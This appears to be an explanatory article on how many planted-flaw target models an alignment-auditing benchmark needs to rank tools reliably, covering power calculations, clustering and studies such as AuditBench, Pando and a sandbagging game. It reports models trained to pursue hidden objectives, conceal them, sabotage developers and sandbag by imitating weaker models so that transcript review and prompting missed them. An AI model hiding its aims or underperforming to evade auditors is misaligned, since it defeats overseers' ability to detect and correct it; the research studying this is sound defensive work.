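# How many test cases an interpretability benchmark needs to rank methods reliably

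## Ranking auditing tools by the planted flaws they find

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. Alignment auditing uses such explanations to look for aims or habits that a model's developers did not intend. Some auditing tools only put questions to the model, while others read or alter its internal activity as it answers. To find out which tools work, researchers deliberately train a hidden behaviour, called a planted flaw, into a target model and see whether an auditor finds it. A benchmark is a collection of target models used to compare several tools, and people usually read the results as a ranking. Many of these collections hold a few dozen models or fewer, so the ranking may depend partly on which flaws happened to be included.

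### The 2025 auditing game

Much later work builds on a test that had a single target model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran this test, a blind auditing game described in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. A reward model is a second AI that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The team made up 52 preferences for reward models, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, and the target model added chocolate to sushi. It also learned never to reveal why. Four other teams, who knew none of this, investigated the model, and three of them found the hidden objective.

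This result provides very little evidence about which tool is best, and Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The teams combined methods as they liked, so no tool had its own score. The team that failed was also the only one without access to the training data, but if one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be that team. The way the other teams succeeded is better evidence that the data mattered. They found the small part of the training data that described the 52 preferences and worked out the rest from it. Even if all four teams had been identical, with the same tools and access, three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%.

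Even the wins are hard to credit to particular tools. One researcher on the best-performing team took 90 minutes to find the crucial data with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Anthropic later found that a plain semantic search of the training data, using the same prompt, turned up the same kind of documents equally well. The autoencoder did better with a suspicious recipe for a chocolate omelette. It led back to the reward-model preferences, whereas the search returned only more recipes.

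Human auditors cannot replay the game because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with investigator agents, language models that use auditing tools to examine a target model and then name the suspected flaw. A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Researchers can rerun agents from the same state as often as their budget allows, so they can measure the solve rate very precisely, but only for one hidden objective. A tool that does well here might be useless against a model that secretly favours one country. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, which may make the rate unrepresentative.

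### Why researchers plant flaws, and why so few

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know the right answer in advance, so they can score an audit against it. Nobody has a known answer to check against when a flaw occurs naturally. An auditor who reports that a commercial model has a secret loyalty may be right or may have read too much into a few odd replies, and one who reports nothing may have missed something.

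Planting a flaw takes a lot of work, though. To plant just one for the auditing game, the researchers invented the 52 preferences, generated documents about them, trained the model on those documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52. They held back the other five to check that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. The model still readily admitted what it was doing, so they trained it further to conceal it.

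Automation reduces the work of building a benchmark but does not eliminate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used automated pipelines and still needed, for each behaviour, 6,000 chat transcripts for one training method and 40,000 documents for another. It also trained the models not to confess and checked that the behaviour survived this training. Installing 14 behaviours in four ways each produced 56 target models. Testing 13 tool configurations on every model, with 16 attempts per pairing, takes 11,648 attempts, and the agent writes about 25,000 tokens in each before it guesses. One more target model would add 208 attempts, and one more tool would add 896.

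### A table of scores

The table below shows invented results from such a benchmark, in which an investigator agent tries to find five planted flaws using each of three tools. With "chat", the agent can only converse with the target model. With "prefill", it can also write the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. With "activation reader", it sees a summary of the model's internal activity. The agent makes two attempts at each flaw with each tool, and each cell gives the number of successes.

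| Planted flaw | Chat | Prefill | Activation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters users | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Favours one country | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Invents citations | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Promotes itself | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheats on code tests | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Successes out of 10** | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **Tool average** | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Each row is an item, which is one test case consisting of a target model and its planted flaw. A run is one complete attempt by one tool on one item. The two runs in a cell repeat the same item, so they don't add to the count of five items. A tool's average is the share of its runs in which it led to the right answer. Ranking the tools by this average puts the activation reader first and chat last.

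That order depends on the choice of the fifth flaw. Without the last row, all the tools tie at 5 successes out of 8. If the benchmark's makers had instead chosen a fifth flaw on which each tool did exactly as well as it does on invented citations, the same tools would rank differently, with prefill first at 7 successes, chat second at 6, and the activation reader last at 5.

The standard error puts a number on this fragility. It estimates how far a tool average would typically stray if someone drew a fresh set of flaws of the same kind. To get it, one takes the spread of the tool's scores from flaw to flaw (the standard deviation) and divides by the square root of the number of flaws. The activation reader scored 50%, 100%, 0%, 100% and 100%, a standard deviation of about 45 points, so its standard error is about 20 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions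 of the whole experiment, 95% of such ranges would contain the true average. The usual shortcut is to go two standard errors either way, which for the activation reader gives 30% to 110%. The impossible upper end is a sign that the shortcut was not made for five flaws. (The range of 19% to 99% for the four human teams is also a 95% interval, but from an exact method that cannot overshoot.)

The ranking depends more on the gap between two tools than on either average. When the two are compared flaw by flaw, the activation reader leads chat by 20 points, with a standard error of 34. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general, because they can cancel the noise that two systems share. Pairing cancels no noise here, because the activation reader does best on the two flaws that chat misses completely.

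It is easy to understate the standard error by treating the activation reader's ten runs as ten independent observations, which gives about 14 points instead of 20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) discusses the same mistake in language tests that ask several questions about one passage. Those questions form a cluster, and if their scores always agree, the whole cluster provides only as much information as one observation. AuditBench's 56 models also form clusters because they share 14 behaviours.

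Every row in a table like this one contains a flaw, so the table doesn't penalize a tool that makes the agent suspicious of everything. Some tests therefore include clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor three models trained to sabotage their developer and two benign ones. With help from an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs.

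### Four meanings of sample size

The hypothetical benchmark has five flaws, two runs per cell and three tools. If its makers installed every flaw the same way, it has only one training method. Any of these numbers could be taken as the sample size, but each is relevant to a different question.

The number of planted flaws determines how well the result carries over to other flaws. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's February 2026 summary of its publication on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is uncertain which is better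 on the wider population. Anyone recommending an auditing tool to others needs to know how it compares on the wider population of flaws.

If the agent made 100 runs per cell and the success rates stayed the same, there would be little doubt about how the tools do on these five flaws, but the activation reader's standard error for flaws in general would still be about 20 points. A single run per cell is still too few. Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks graded by a language model, that a single-run design cannot measure its own noise. Each repeat also has to produce a new reply. In Anand's experiment, the software at first answered 99.8% of the repeat requests with a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

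The number of tools matters when estimating how much tools differ from one another in general, and three tools give a very poor estimate. Anand compared 42 systems, and the uncertainty about the spread between them was still larger than the estimate itself. Adding tools doesn't make the comparison between any two of them more precise. It does create more opportunities for a gap to appear by chance, because three tools make 3 pairs and thirteen make 78.

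In *The Model Organism Lottery* ("model organism" is the field's usual term for a target model), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) installed the same three behaviours with seven training methods and tuned the models to show each behaviour about equally often. The tools' performance still varied widely with the training method. They advise against treating the result from any single model as meaningful by itself. A benchmark with 500 flaws, all installed in one way, could still leave open whether its ranking holds for flaws introduced another way.

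### Reliability and validity

All four questions are about reliability, meaning whether the tools would rank in the same order if someone rebuilt the benchmark with other flaws, runs, competitors or training methods. The benchmark's validity is a separate matter, and depends on whether a tool that finds planted flaws will also find real ones.

A ranking can be very reliable and still mislead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a coding test whose rankings barely change from one run to the next. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those trained on that site. The test therefore measures memory, and adding more items from the same site would only make that measurement more precise.

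Something similar could happen with planted flaws. The target model in the 2025 game had learned its objective from documents that openly discussed that objective. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed something about the reward-model preferences. A member of the team called these leaks purely an artefact of the training, and expected a rate near zero if the documents had been in the model's original training data. A tool good at catching such leaks could rank first in every repetition and then fail on a model that does not leak.

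In *Pando*, a benchmark of planted decision rules, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give up some realism for control. They argue that failures are still informative because a tool that struggles in a simplified setting is unlikely to manage a real audit. This argument assumes that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. They often seem to be, since Szablewski and colleagues found that flaws were frequently harder to read when the training was closer to a developer's normal process. But in *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to the models' general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that crude training can make a flaw harder to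 find as well as easier. If so, a tool's failure on a damaged model is weaker evidence than the Pando argument assumes.

Adding more items of the same kind will not settle that dispute. Reliability is easier to work on, and researchers have three statistical methods for it. A power calculation estimates how many flaws a benchmark needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size between two tools. Item response theory treats each success or failure as the product of an underlying ability, and estimates the tools' ability and the flaws' difficulty on one scale. Generalizability theory, which Anand used, splits the variation in scores by source, such as tool, flaw and run, and uses the results to predict how reliable a differently built benchmark would be.

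## How many flaws a power calculation asks for

In the invented table, the activation reader led chat by 20 points, with a standard error of 34. If the tools' scores varied from flaw to flaw as much as they do in that table, a benchmark would need about 113 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of 20 points. This chance is called the power of the test, and 80% is the usual target.

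*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recounts that in 2020 Card and colleagues found many of the test sets in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, too small to detect the small improvements that researchers were reporting. A test that small misses most real differences. It also exaggerates the ones it does detect, because only an unusually large estimate can reach statistical significance.

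### The formula for two tools on the same flaws

A run scores 1 if the agent names the flaw and 0 if it does not. The chance of success depends on how good the tool is on average, how difficult the flaw is for every tool, and how well this tool suits this flaw, which is the tool-by-flaw interaction. Sheshadri and colleagues found a large interaction in AuditBench. For models that defer to users, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs when it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, and in 17 of 64 with chat alone. For models with an animal-welfare behaviour, the order reversed, with 37 successes using the transcripts and 60 with chat alone.

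The calculation needs the variance from each source of noise. Let s² be the variance of the tool-by-flaw interaction, and let e² be the run-to-run variance, which is how much the result varies when the same tool is run on the same flaw again. Let r be the number of runs of each tool on each flaw.

Subtracting one tool's score from the other's on the same flaw cancels the flaw's difficulty, which affects both scores equally. What remains is the true gap between the tools, d, plus noise from each tool's interaction with the flaw and the luck in its runs. Averaging r runs divides the run-to-run variance by r. Both tools contribute noise, so the difference on a single flaw has a variance of 2s² + 2e²/r. Averaging over n flaws divides this variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the measured gap.

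The usual test declares a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the tools are equally good. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. For the measured gap to clear the bar in 80% of benchmarks, the true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

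n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2s² + 2e²/r) / d²

This is a simplified version of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which also allows the two systems to differ in variance and number of runs.

Testing both tools on the same flaws, called pairing, avoids the noise that would arise if one tool got a harder set. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, two systems' scores on the same questions correlate at 0.5, and pairing cuts both the variance and the number of questions needed by a third. But pairing helps only if the tools tend to do well on the same flaws. In the invented table they don't, and pairing raises the variance from 0.45 to 0.575.

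### A running example with assumed values

The calculation assumes s² = 0.045 and e² = 0.20, neither of which was measured on an auditing benchmark. With s² at 0.045, a tool's success rate on a flaw typically differs by about 21 percentage points from what the tool's average and the flaw's difficulty would suggest. With e² at 0.20, runs are about as unpredictable as if every tool found every flaw 28% of the time, or 72% of the time. The table gives the number of flaws needed for 80% power, rounded up.

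| True gap between the tools | 1 run per flaw | 4 runs | 16 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,537 | 596 | 361 | 283 |
| 10 points | 385 | 149 | 91 | 71 |
| 20 points | 97 | 38 | 23 | 18 |
| 30 points | 43 | 17 | 11 | 8 |

With one run per flaw, these assumptions imply that the two tools disagree on about half of the flaws. Over 385 flaws, the better tool would succeed alone on about 115 and the worse tool alone on about 77. The 10-point gap is this difference of about 38 flaws, which is fairly small, so detecting it takes many flaws.

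Halving the gap quadruples the number of flaws needed, so the choice of d matters more than anything else in the formula. Jarmak recommends setting d to the smallest improvement that would change a decision, before anyone sees the results. Using the gap observed in the benchmark results instead makes the calculation circular, because a smaller observed gap always gives lower power.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) shows that the share of tasks needed varies widely, even between finished benchmarks. Huang replayed the published results of AI agents in random order and checked when a partial run reliably gave the same verdicts as the full benchmark. When any lead counted as a win, one benchmark needed 15% of its tasks and another needed 90%. For a third, a set of software repairs called SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, though it needed fewer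 tasks when a win required a lead of 5 or 10 points. Matching the full benchmark is also easier than meeting the formula's target, which concerns flaws that nobody has planted yet.

Under the same assumptions, a benchmark with 14 independent flaws and 16 runs on each would be underpowered. The standard error of a gap between two tools would be about 9 points, so a true gap of 10 points would reach significance only about one time in five. The observed gap would have to be at least 18 points to be significant, so every significant result that favored the better tool would overstate its lead by more than three quarters.

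### Why runs cannot replace flaws

Going from 1 run to 16 reduces the number of flaws needed to detect a 10-point gap from 385 to 91. More runs could reduce it by at most another 20, because repeats shrink the term 2e²/r but don't change 2s². With 14 flaws and unlimited runs, the smallest gap the benchmark could detect with 80% power would still be about 22 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with 198 questions. Using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

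How soon repeats stop helping depends on how much of the noise comes from flaws and how much from runs, which researchers often don't know. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how much scores changed over 27 separate lineages in which a model revised the software around it. The experiment could detect an average change as small as about 6.7 points, but the 27 results alone don't show how much repeats would lower that threshold. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 5.9 points if the run-to-run standard deviation was 4 points, as it was for one version that the researchers repeated, but to 2.1 points if the standard deviation was 8.

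At the other extreme, an experimenter can put every run into one test case. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on a single task and estimated that telling similar agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Those runs would show only which agent is better at that task. The agents had tuned their solutions on one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. The ranking of the agents also reversed when the researchers changed the underlying model. Repeated runs of the 2025 auditing game would likewise give results for only one test case.

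### The minimum for yes-or-no results

The formula assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for a handful of flaws. The sign test, which doesn't need this assumption, ignores every flaw that both tools found or both missed and counts how many of the rest each tool found. If the tools are equally good, each of the remaining flaws is equally likely to have been found by either one.

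A two-sided sign test at the 5% level can show a difference between two tools only if they disagree on at least six flaws. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either tool, the probability that five all favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, where the factor of 2 allows for either tool being the winner. For six, the probability is about 0.031. If one disagreement goes the other way, the test needs at least nine in total, and if two do, it needs twelve. No result from the five-flaw table could therefore have been significant, and extra runs on those five flaws would not have changed this, since the test would still have at most five flaws to count.

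Six disagreements are the minimum for a significant result, but they don't guarantee adequate power. A tool that wins 90% of disagreements in the long run has only a 53% chance of winning all six. If two tools disagree on a quarter of flaws, a benchmark needs 24 flaws on average to produce six disagreements.

A one-sided test appears to lower the minimum to five, and the change is easy to overlook. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) compared ways of leaking test questions into a model's training. All five of their repeats gave the same order, and they reported p = 0.031 for each of three comparisons. That is the one-sided value, which is appropriate only if they had committed to the direction in advance. Correcting for the three comparisons raised it to 0.094, and they did not claim significance.

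A t-test can reach significance with fewer than six flaws because it uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. But it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and its threshold for significance is higher when there are few of them. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lead came from one task, where the difference was 0.300. After three repeats of the whole comparison, that task showed no difference and the overall lead was 0.0035, which is 2.41 standard errors from zero. That exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 but not 2.776, the correct threshold for five tasks.

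### Many tools and related flaws

The numbers so far are for two tools chosen in advance. With thirteen tools there are 78 comparisons, and about four would be significant at the 5% level even if all the tools were equally good. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing 5% by the number of tests. For 78 tests, a gap then has to exceed 3.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the number of flaws needed rises by a factor of about 2.3. In the running example, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 210 flaws with sixteen runs each, or nearly 890 with one run each.

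Some options require fewer flaws. Testing only whether each of twelve tools beats plain chat takes 12 tests, which lowers the factor to about 1.75. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method, which tests the clearest difference at the full Bonferroni standard and relaxes the standard slightly at each step. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all reported findings. With either method, the library counts every pair, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

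Ranking all thirteen tools remains hard with any of these corrections. If the tools' true success rates are evenly spaced from 22% to 58%, neighbours are 3 points apart, and separating one pair of neighbours would take about 1,000 flaws at sixteen runs each, before any correction. Distinguishing the best tool from the worst would take a small fraction of that number, so a benchmark too small to produce a ranking may still sort tools into good and bad.

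The other correction is for clusters of related flaws, such as AuditBench's four models for each of 14 behaviours. Survey statisticians allow for clusters with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related items in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 4 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 56 models count as 56 / 2.5, or about 22 independent flaws. At sixteen runs each, the smallest detectable gap between two tools is then about 20 points, or about 30 points after a Bonferroni correction for 78 pairs. Making more models with the same 14 behaviours would not help much, because at this correlation any number of them would count as at most 28 independent flaws.

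Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested predictions of this kind against real results. One benchmark consisted of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The textbook design effect understated this increase by 13% to 21%, depending on how many templates the test used. This was mainly because the benchmark had a limited number of templates, and the more varied test used a large share of them. Once Qiu allowed for this, the typical prediction was within a few percent.

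Guessing ρ is also risky. In Qiu's results, it was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository. The 56 audited models would count as 17 independent flaws at the first value and 50 at the second. A small pilot can be inaccurate too, since pilots with six source questions gave predictions from 38% too low to 20% too high. Even the full benchmark may have too few groups to give a reliable estimate afterwards. On the 10-template test, a standard method that resamples whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time.

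For comparing tools, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the tools' score differences on related models, which may be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. Four models with the same behaviour may be hard for every tool, but pairing cancels that shared difficulty. In the software tasks, most of the correlation disappeared once Qiu removed the effect of task difficulty. The four models could still all favour the same tool, and pairing would not remove that correlation.

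### Comparing two systems and bounding one

Tests for rare failures need far more cases. Red-team suites are sets of prompts that test whether a model behaves safely, often by trying to draw harmful answers from it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight suites to detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% between two models. Power ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided test.

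The ends of that range are less informative than they look because neither suite tries to provoke harmful answers. The one with 250 prompts tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the one with 2,100 is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. HarmBench and AdvBench, two well-known suites that do try to provoke harmful answers, had a power of 18.7% and 22.6%. The harm rates are assumptions too, and at a rate of 8% half of the suites would have enough power. Kaur's prompt counts also match the formula without pairing. A paired comparison would need fewer prompts if both models tend to fail on the same ones, but many prompts are variations on a few templates, which would increase the number needed.

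Kaur distinguishes this task from the much easier one of bounding a single model's harm rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts, a harm rate of 1% is implausible, because a model with that rate would answer all of them harmlessly less than 5% of the time. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to set this bound, but none has 80% power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

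A benchmark for auditing tools can likewise be large enough to show that a tool is good but too small to show that it is better than another. If a tool finds all of 14 independent flaws, with one run on each, its true success rate is at least 81%, with 95% confidence. That may be all a company needs to know before adopting it. If a second tool finds nine of the same 14, the two tools disagree on five flaws, all in the first tool's favour, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

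### When the formula gives a small number

Some entries in the table of required flaws look too low. For a 30-point gap and unlimited runs, the formula gives 8 flaws, but a t-test would need 10. With so few flaws, the benchmark's estimate of the noise is unreliable, so the threshold for significance has to be higher. The error is modest, but the figure of 10 assumes that the differences between tools follow a normal distribution, which real differences may not.

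Shihab and colleagues tested such a formula on contamination audits, which check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. They estimated from pilot data how strongly a detector responds to questions the model has seen, used a normal approximation to calculate how many questions would give 80% power, and then ran the audit many times at that size. In their largest experiment, nine combinations of model and text passed their checks for a fair test. All nine fell short of 80% power, with actual power between 1% and 74%. The formula typically gave about 59% of the number of questions the audit needed.

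The pilot estimates held up fairly well on new data, so they probably did not cause the shortfall. The researchers suspect both the normal approximation, which is least accurate for the small samples that the formula recommended, and a significance test that was stricter than its nominal 5%, but they did not separate the two causes. In an earlier round with three combinations, they tried adding 40% to the recommended number. Two combinations still clearly fell short of 80% power, and it was unclear whether the third reached it.

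Simulating the planned test worked much better. The researchers drew artificial audits of various sizes from the pilot data, ran the significance test on each, and picked a size at which it succeeded often enough. In eight of the nine cases, this gave between 1 and 2 times the number of questions needed, and actual power was between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, the simulation produced no number. The formula had given 22 questions for that case, which resulted in a power of 1%.

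The makers of a benchmark of planted flaws could use this method. They would draw flaws at random from a pilot, keeping each flaw's results for all the tools together, and count how often the planned test picked out the better tool. They would need to treat all the runs on one flaw as a single observation, as Shihab and colleagues do with all the responses to one question. The simulation would still cover only the kinds of flaw in the pilot.

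Small samples cause similar problems for confidence intervals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often various intervals contained the true success rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual 95% interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate. In the simulations, these intervals were too narrow, and even with 100 questions they contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

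The shortcut works worst when a tool finds every flaw or none. If a tool misses all of 10 flaws, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, a different formula for yes-or-no results, runs from 0% to 28%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single success rate, along with Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible rates and update it with the results. Of the methods they tried for paired comparisons and for related questions, only the Bayesian ones were reliable in small samples. The main simulations favored the Bayesian methods by drawing the true success rates from the same distributions those methods assumed. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the shortcut.

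A paired comparison has an extra problem when the tools agree on most flaws, because only the few disagreements provide information. Opoku and Banahene (2026) encountered this in *CleanScore* when they compared models' answers to benchmark questions with their answers to reworded versions. They considered every possible sample of 50 from a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, most of which showed no difference. The usual 95% interval contained the true value in 91.3% of these samples, and in 94.7% of samples of 200. They therefore don't rely on that interval when there are fewer than 200 questions, or fewer than 30 with a difference, though they describe these limits as practical guardrails and not universal cutoffs.

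Below the limits, they switch to an interval that is valid for any sample size and any pattern of differences. At 200 questions, it extends 19 points either side of the estimate. By the same formula, it would extend 36 points for 56 independent flaws and 73 points for 14. Without any assumption about the pattern of differences, a benchmark of planted flaws could therefore separate only tools with very different scores.

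### Where the variances could come from

The results from the running example depend on its two assumed variances. Doubling s² to 0.09 would raise the number of flaws needed to detect a 10-point gap at sixteen runs from 91 to 161, and lowering it to 0.02 would reduce the number to 51. The calculations show how the required number of flaws changes with each quantity, but establishing that an existing auditing benchmark is too small would require variances measured on its own tools and flaws.

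The assumed value of 0.20 for e² may also not be typical. For yes-or-no results, the average run-to-run variance plus the variance of a tool's success rate across flaws cannot exceed 0.25. The two assumed values add up to 0.245, so flaws could hardly differ in overall difficulty. Such a benchmark would have hardly any flaws that every tool finds or every tool misses.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran the same small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The run-to-run variance was about 0.05 per run, 34% of what it would have been if every task had the same chance of success. If planted flaws behaved like this and s² stayed at 0.045, a 10-point gap would need about 149 flaws at one run each, not 385. Sixteen runs per flaw would reduce that only to 76, so repeats would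 help much less than in the running example.

A few repeats on each flaw give a rough estimate of e². The interaction is harder to estimate because each flaw adds only one example of how two tools differ. Suppose a pilot with 14 independent flaws and 16 runs on each measured exactly the variance assumed above. Even if the differences were normally distributed, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 2.6 times that figure, and detecting a 10-point gap could take anywhere from about 50 to 230 flaws.

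## What experiments with planted flaws have separated

AuditBench and *Pando*, both from 2026, are benchmarks built from models with planted flaws. AuditBench has 14 very different behaviours, each installed in four ways, while *Pando* has 720 models whose flaws are all of one kind, a hidden rule for answering yes or no. On each benchmark, the leading tool probably does better than plain questioning, but the results don't establish which of the top two tools is better.

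### Trojans and sandbagging games

Earlier sets were much smaller. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 trojans in a model that classifies photographs. A trojan is a link between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, one made the model label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Four trojans used a small pasted-in image as the trigger, four used a visual style such as the texture of elephant skin, and four used an everyday object already in the photograph.

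Nine tools generated pictures that were supposed to resemble the trigger, and people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people who saw pictures from only one tool were right at most half the time, whichever tool it was. The group that saw all nine tools' pictures did best, but its lead was not statistically significant.

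With 100 people, a success rate for one tool on one trojan has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. That accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for the choice of trojans. No tool helped people find the four style trojans, so the ranking depended mostly on the other eight. Planting also worked less well for everyday objects, which changed the model's answer in only 31% to 43% of test images, compared with 82% to 100% for pasted images and styles. Casper and colleagues warn that results from only 12 trojans may be sensitive to the details of the experiment.

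*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had even fewer test cases. A sandbagging model hides its abilities by scoring badly on tests. In the main game, a red team trained two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and a blue team tried to tell them apart. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

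Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time, so the scores are weak evidence of how good the blue team's methods are. The second round reused the same models, so it added no new test cases. Counting a practice game, the project had ten models and one blue team, which Taylor and colleagues say is too few to estimate detection rates.

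A handful of models can still disprove a general claim. The red team trained sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model, and neither reading transcripts nor clever prompting reliably exposed them, so a clean transcript does not rule out sandbagging. The red team also gave harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which triggered false alarms in probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The game shows that both failures can happen, but it does not measure how often they would.

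### AuditBench: few flaws of many kinds

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench because earlier work had too few target models to support general conclusions about auditing tools. One of its behaviours, flattery, appears in almost every reply. Others appear only in particular situations, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

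The researchers planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training some models on chat transcripts that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to stop the models confessing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates answers that reveal nothing. In Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), it also sees confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining these choices gives the four training methods.

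The investigator agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. Each run ends with ten guesses and succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, which favours tools that suggest many possibilities.

The three best tools, prefilling, text completion and user sampling, get text out of the target model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any chat, and in user sampling it writes the user's next message instead of its own. The successful versions of all three are "scaffolded", meaning that a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the results to the agent. Honesty steering, which did worst, alters the target model's internal activity to push it towards honest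 answers.

| Configuration | Success rate | Gap to default, in points | Gap in standard errors, 56 independent models | Gap in standard errors, 14 independent behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Default agent (chat only) | 35.5% | | | |
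| Petri transcripts | 30.9% | −4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The success rates come from a rerun after the researchers corrected an error in their training data. The last two columns are estimates that use the running example's assumed variances. If all 56 models count as independent flaws, the standard error of a gap is about 4.5 points. If the gap between tools is always the same across the four models that share a behaviour, there are effectively only 14 flaws with 64 runs each, and the standard error is about 8.3 points. The true standard error is probably between the two.

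Scaffolded text completion is therefore very likely better than chat alone, but in the less favourable case its lead would fall just short of significance after a Bonferroni correction. Correcting for comparisons of twelve tools with the default agent raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors. The order of the top tools is much less certain. Scaffolded text completion leads scaffolded user sampling by 4.8 points, which is 1.1 standard errors with 56 independent flaws and 0.6 with 14. AuditBench can probably separate the scaffolded tools from honesty steering, but its results don't show which scaffolded tool is best.

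Readers can't repeat this calculation with measured variances from the published results, because Sheshadri and colleagues chart each tool's success on each model without giving the counts. Another team could measure the variances, since the agent is public and the project's Hugging Face page, auditing-agents, offers target models and training data. Running just the default agent and one tool 16 times each on every model would take 1,792 runs.

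### How much depends on the training method

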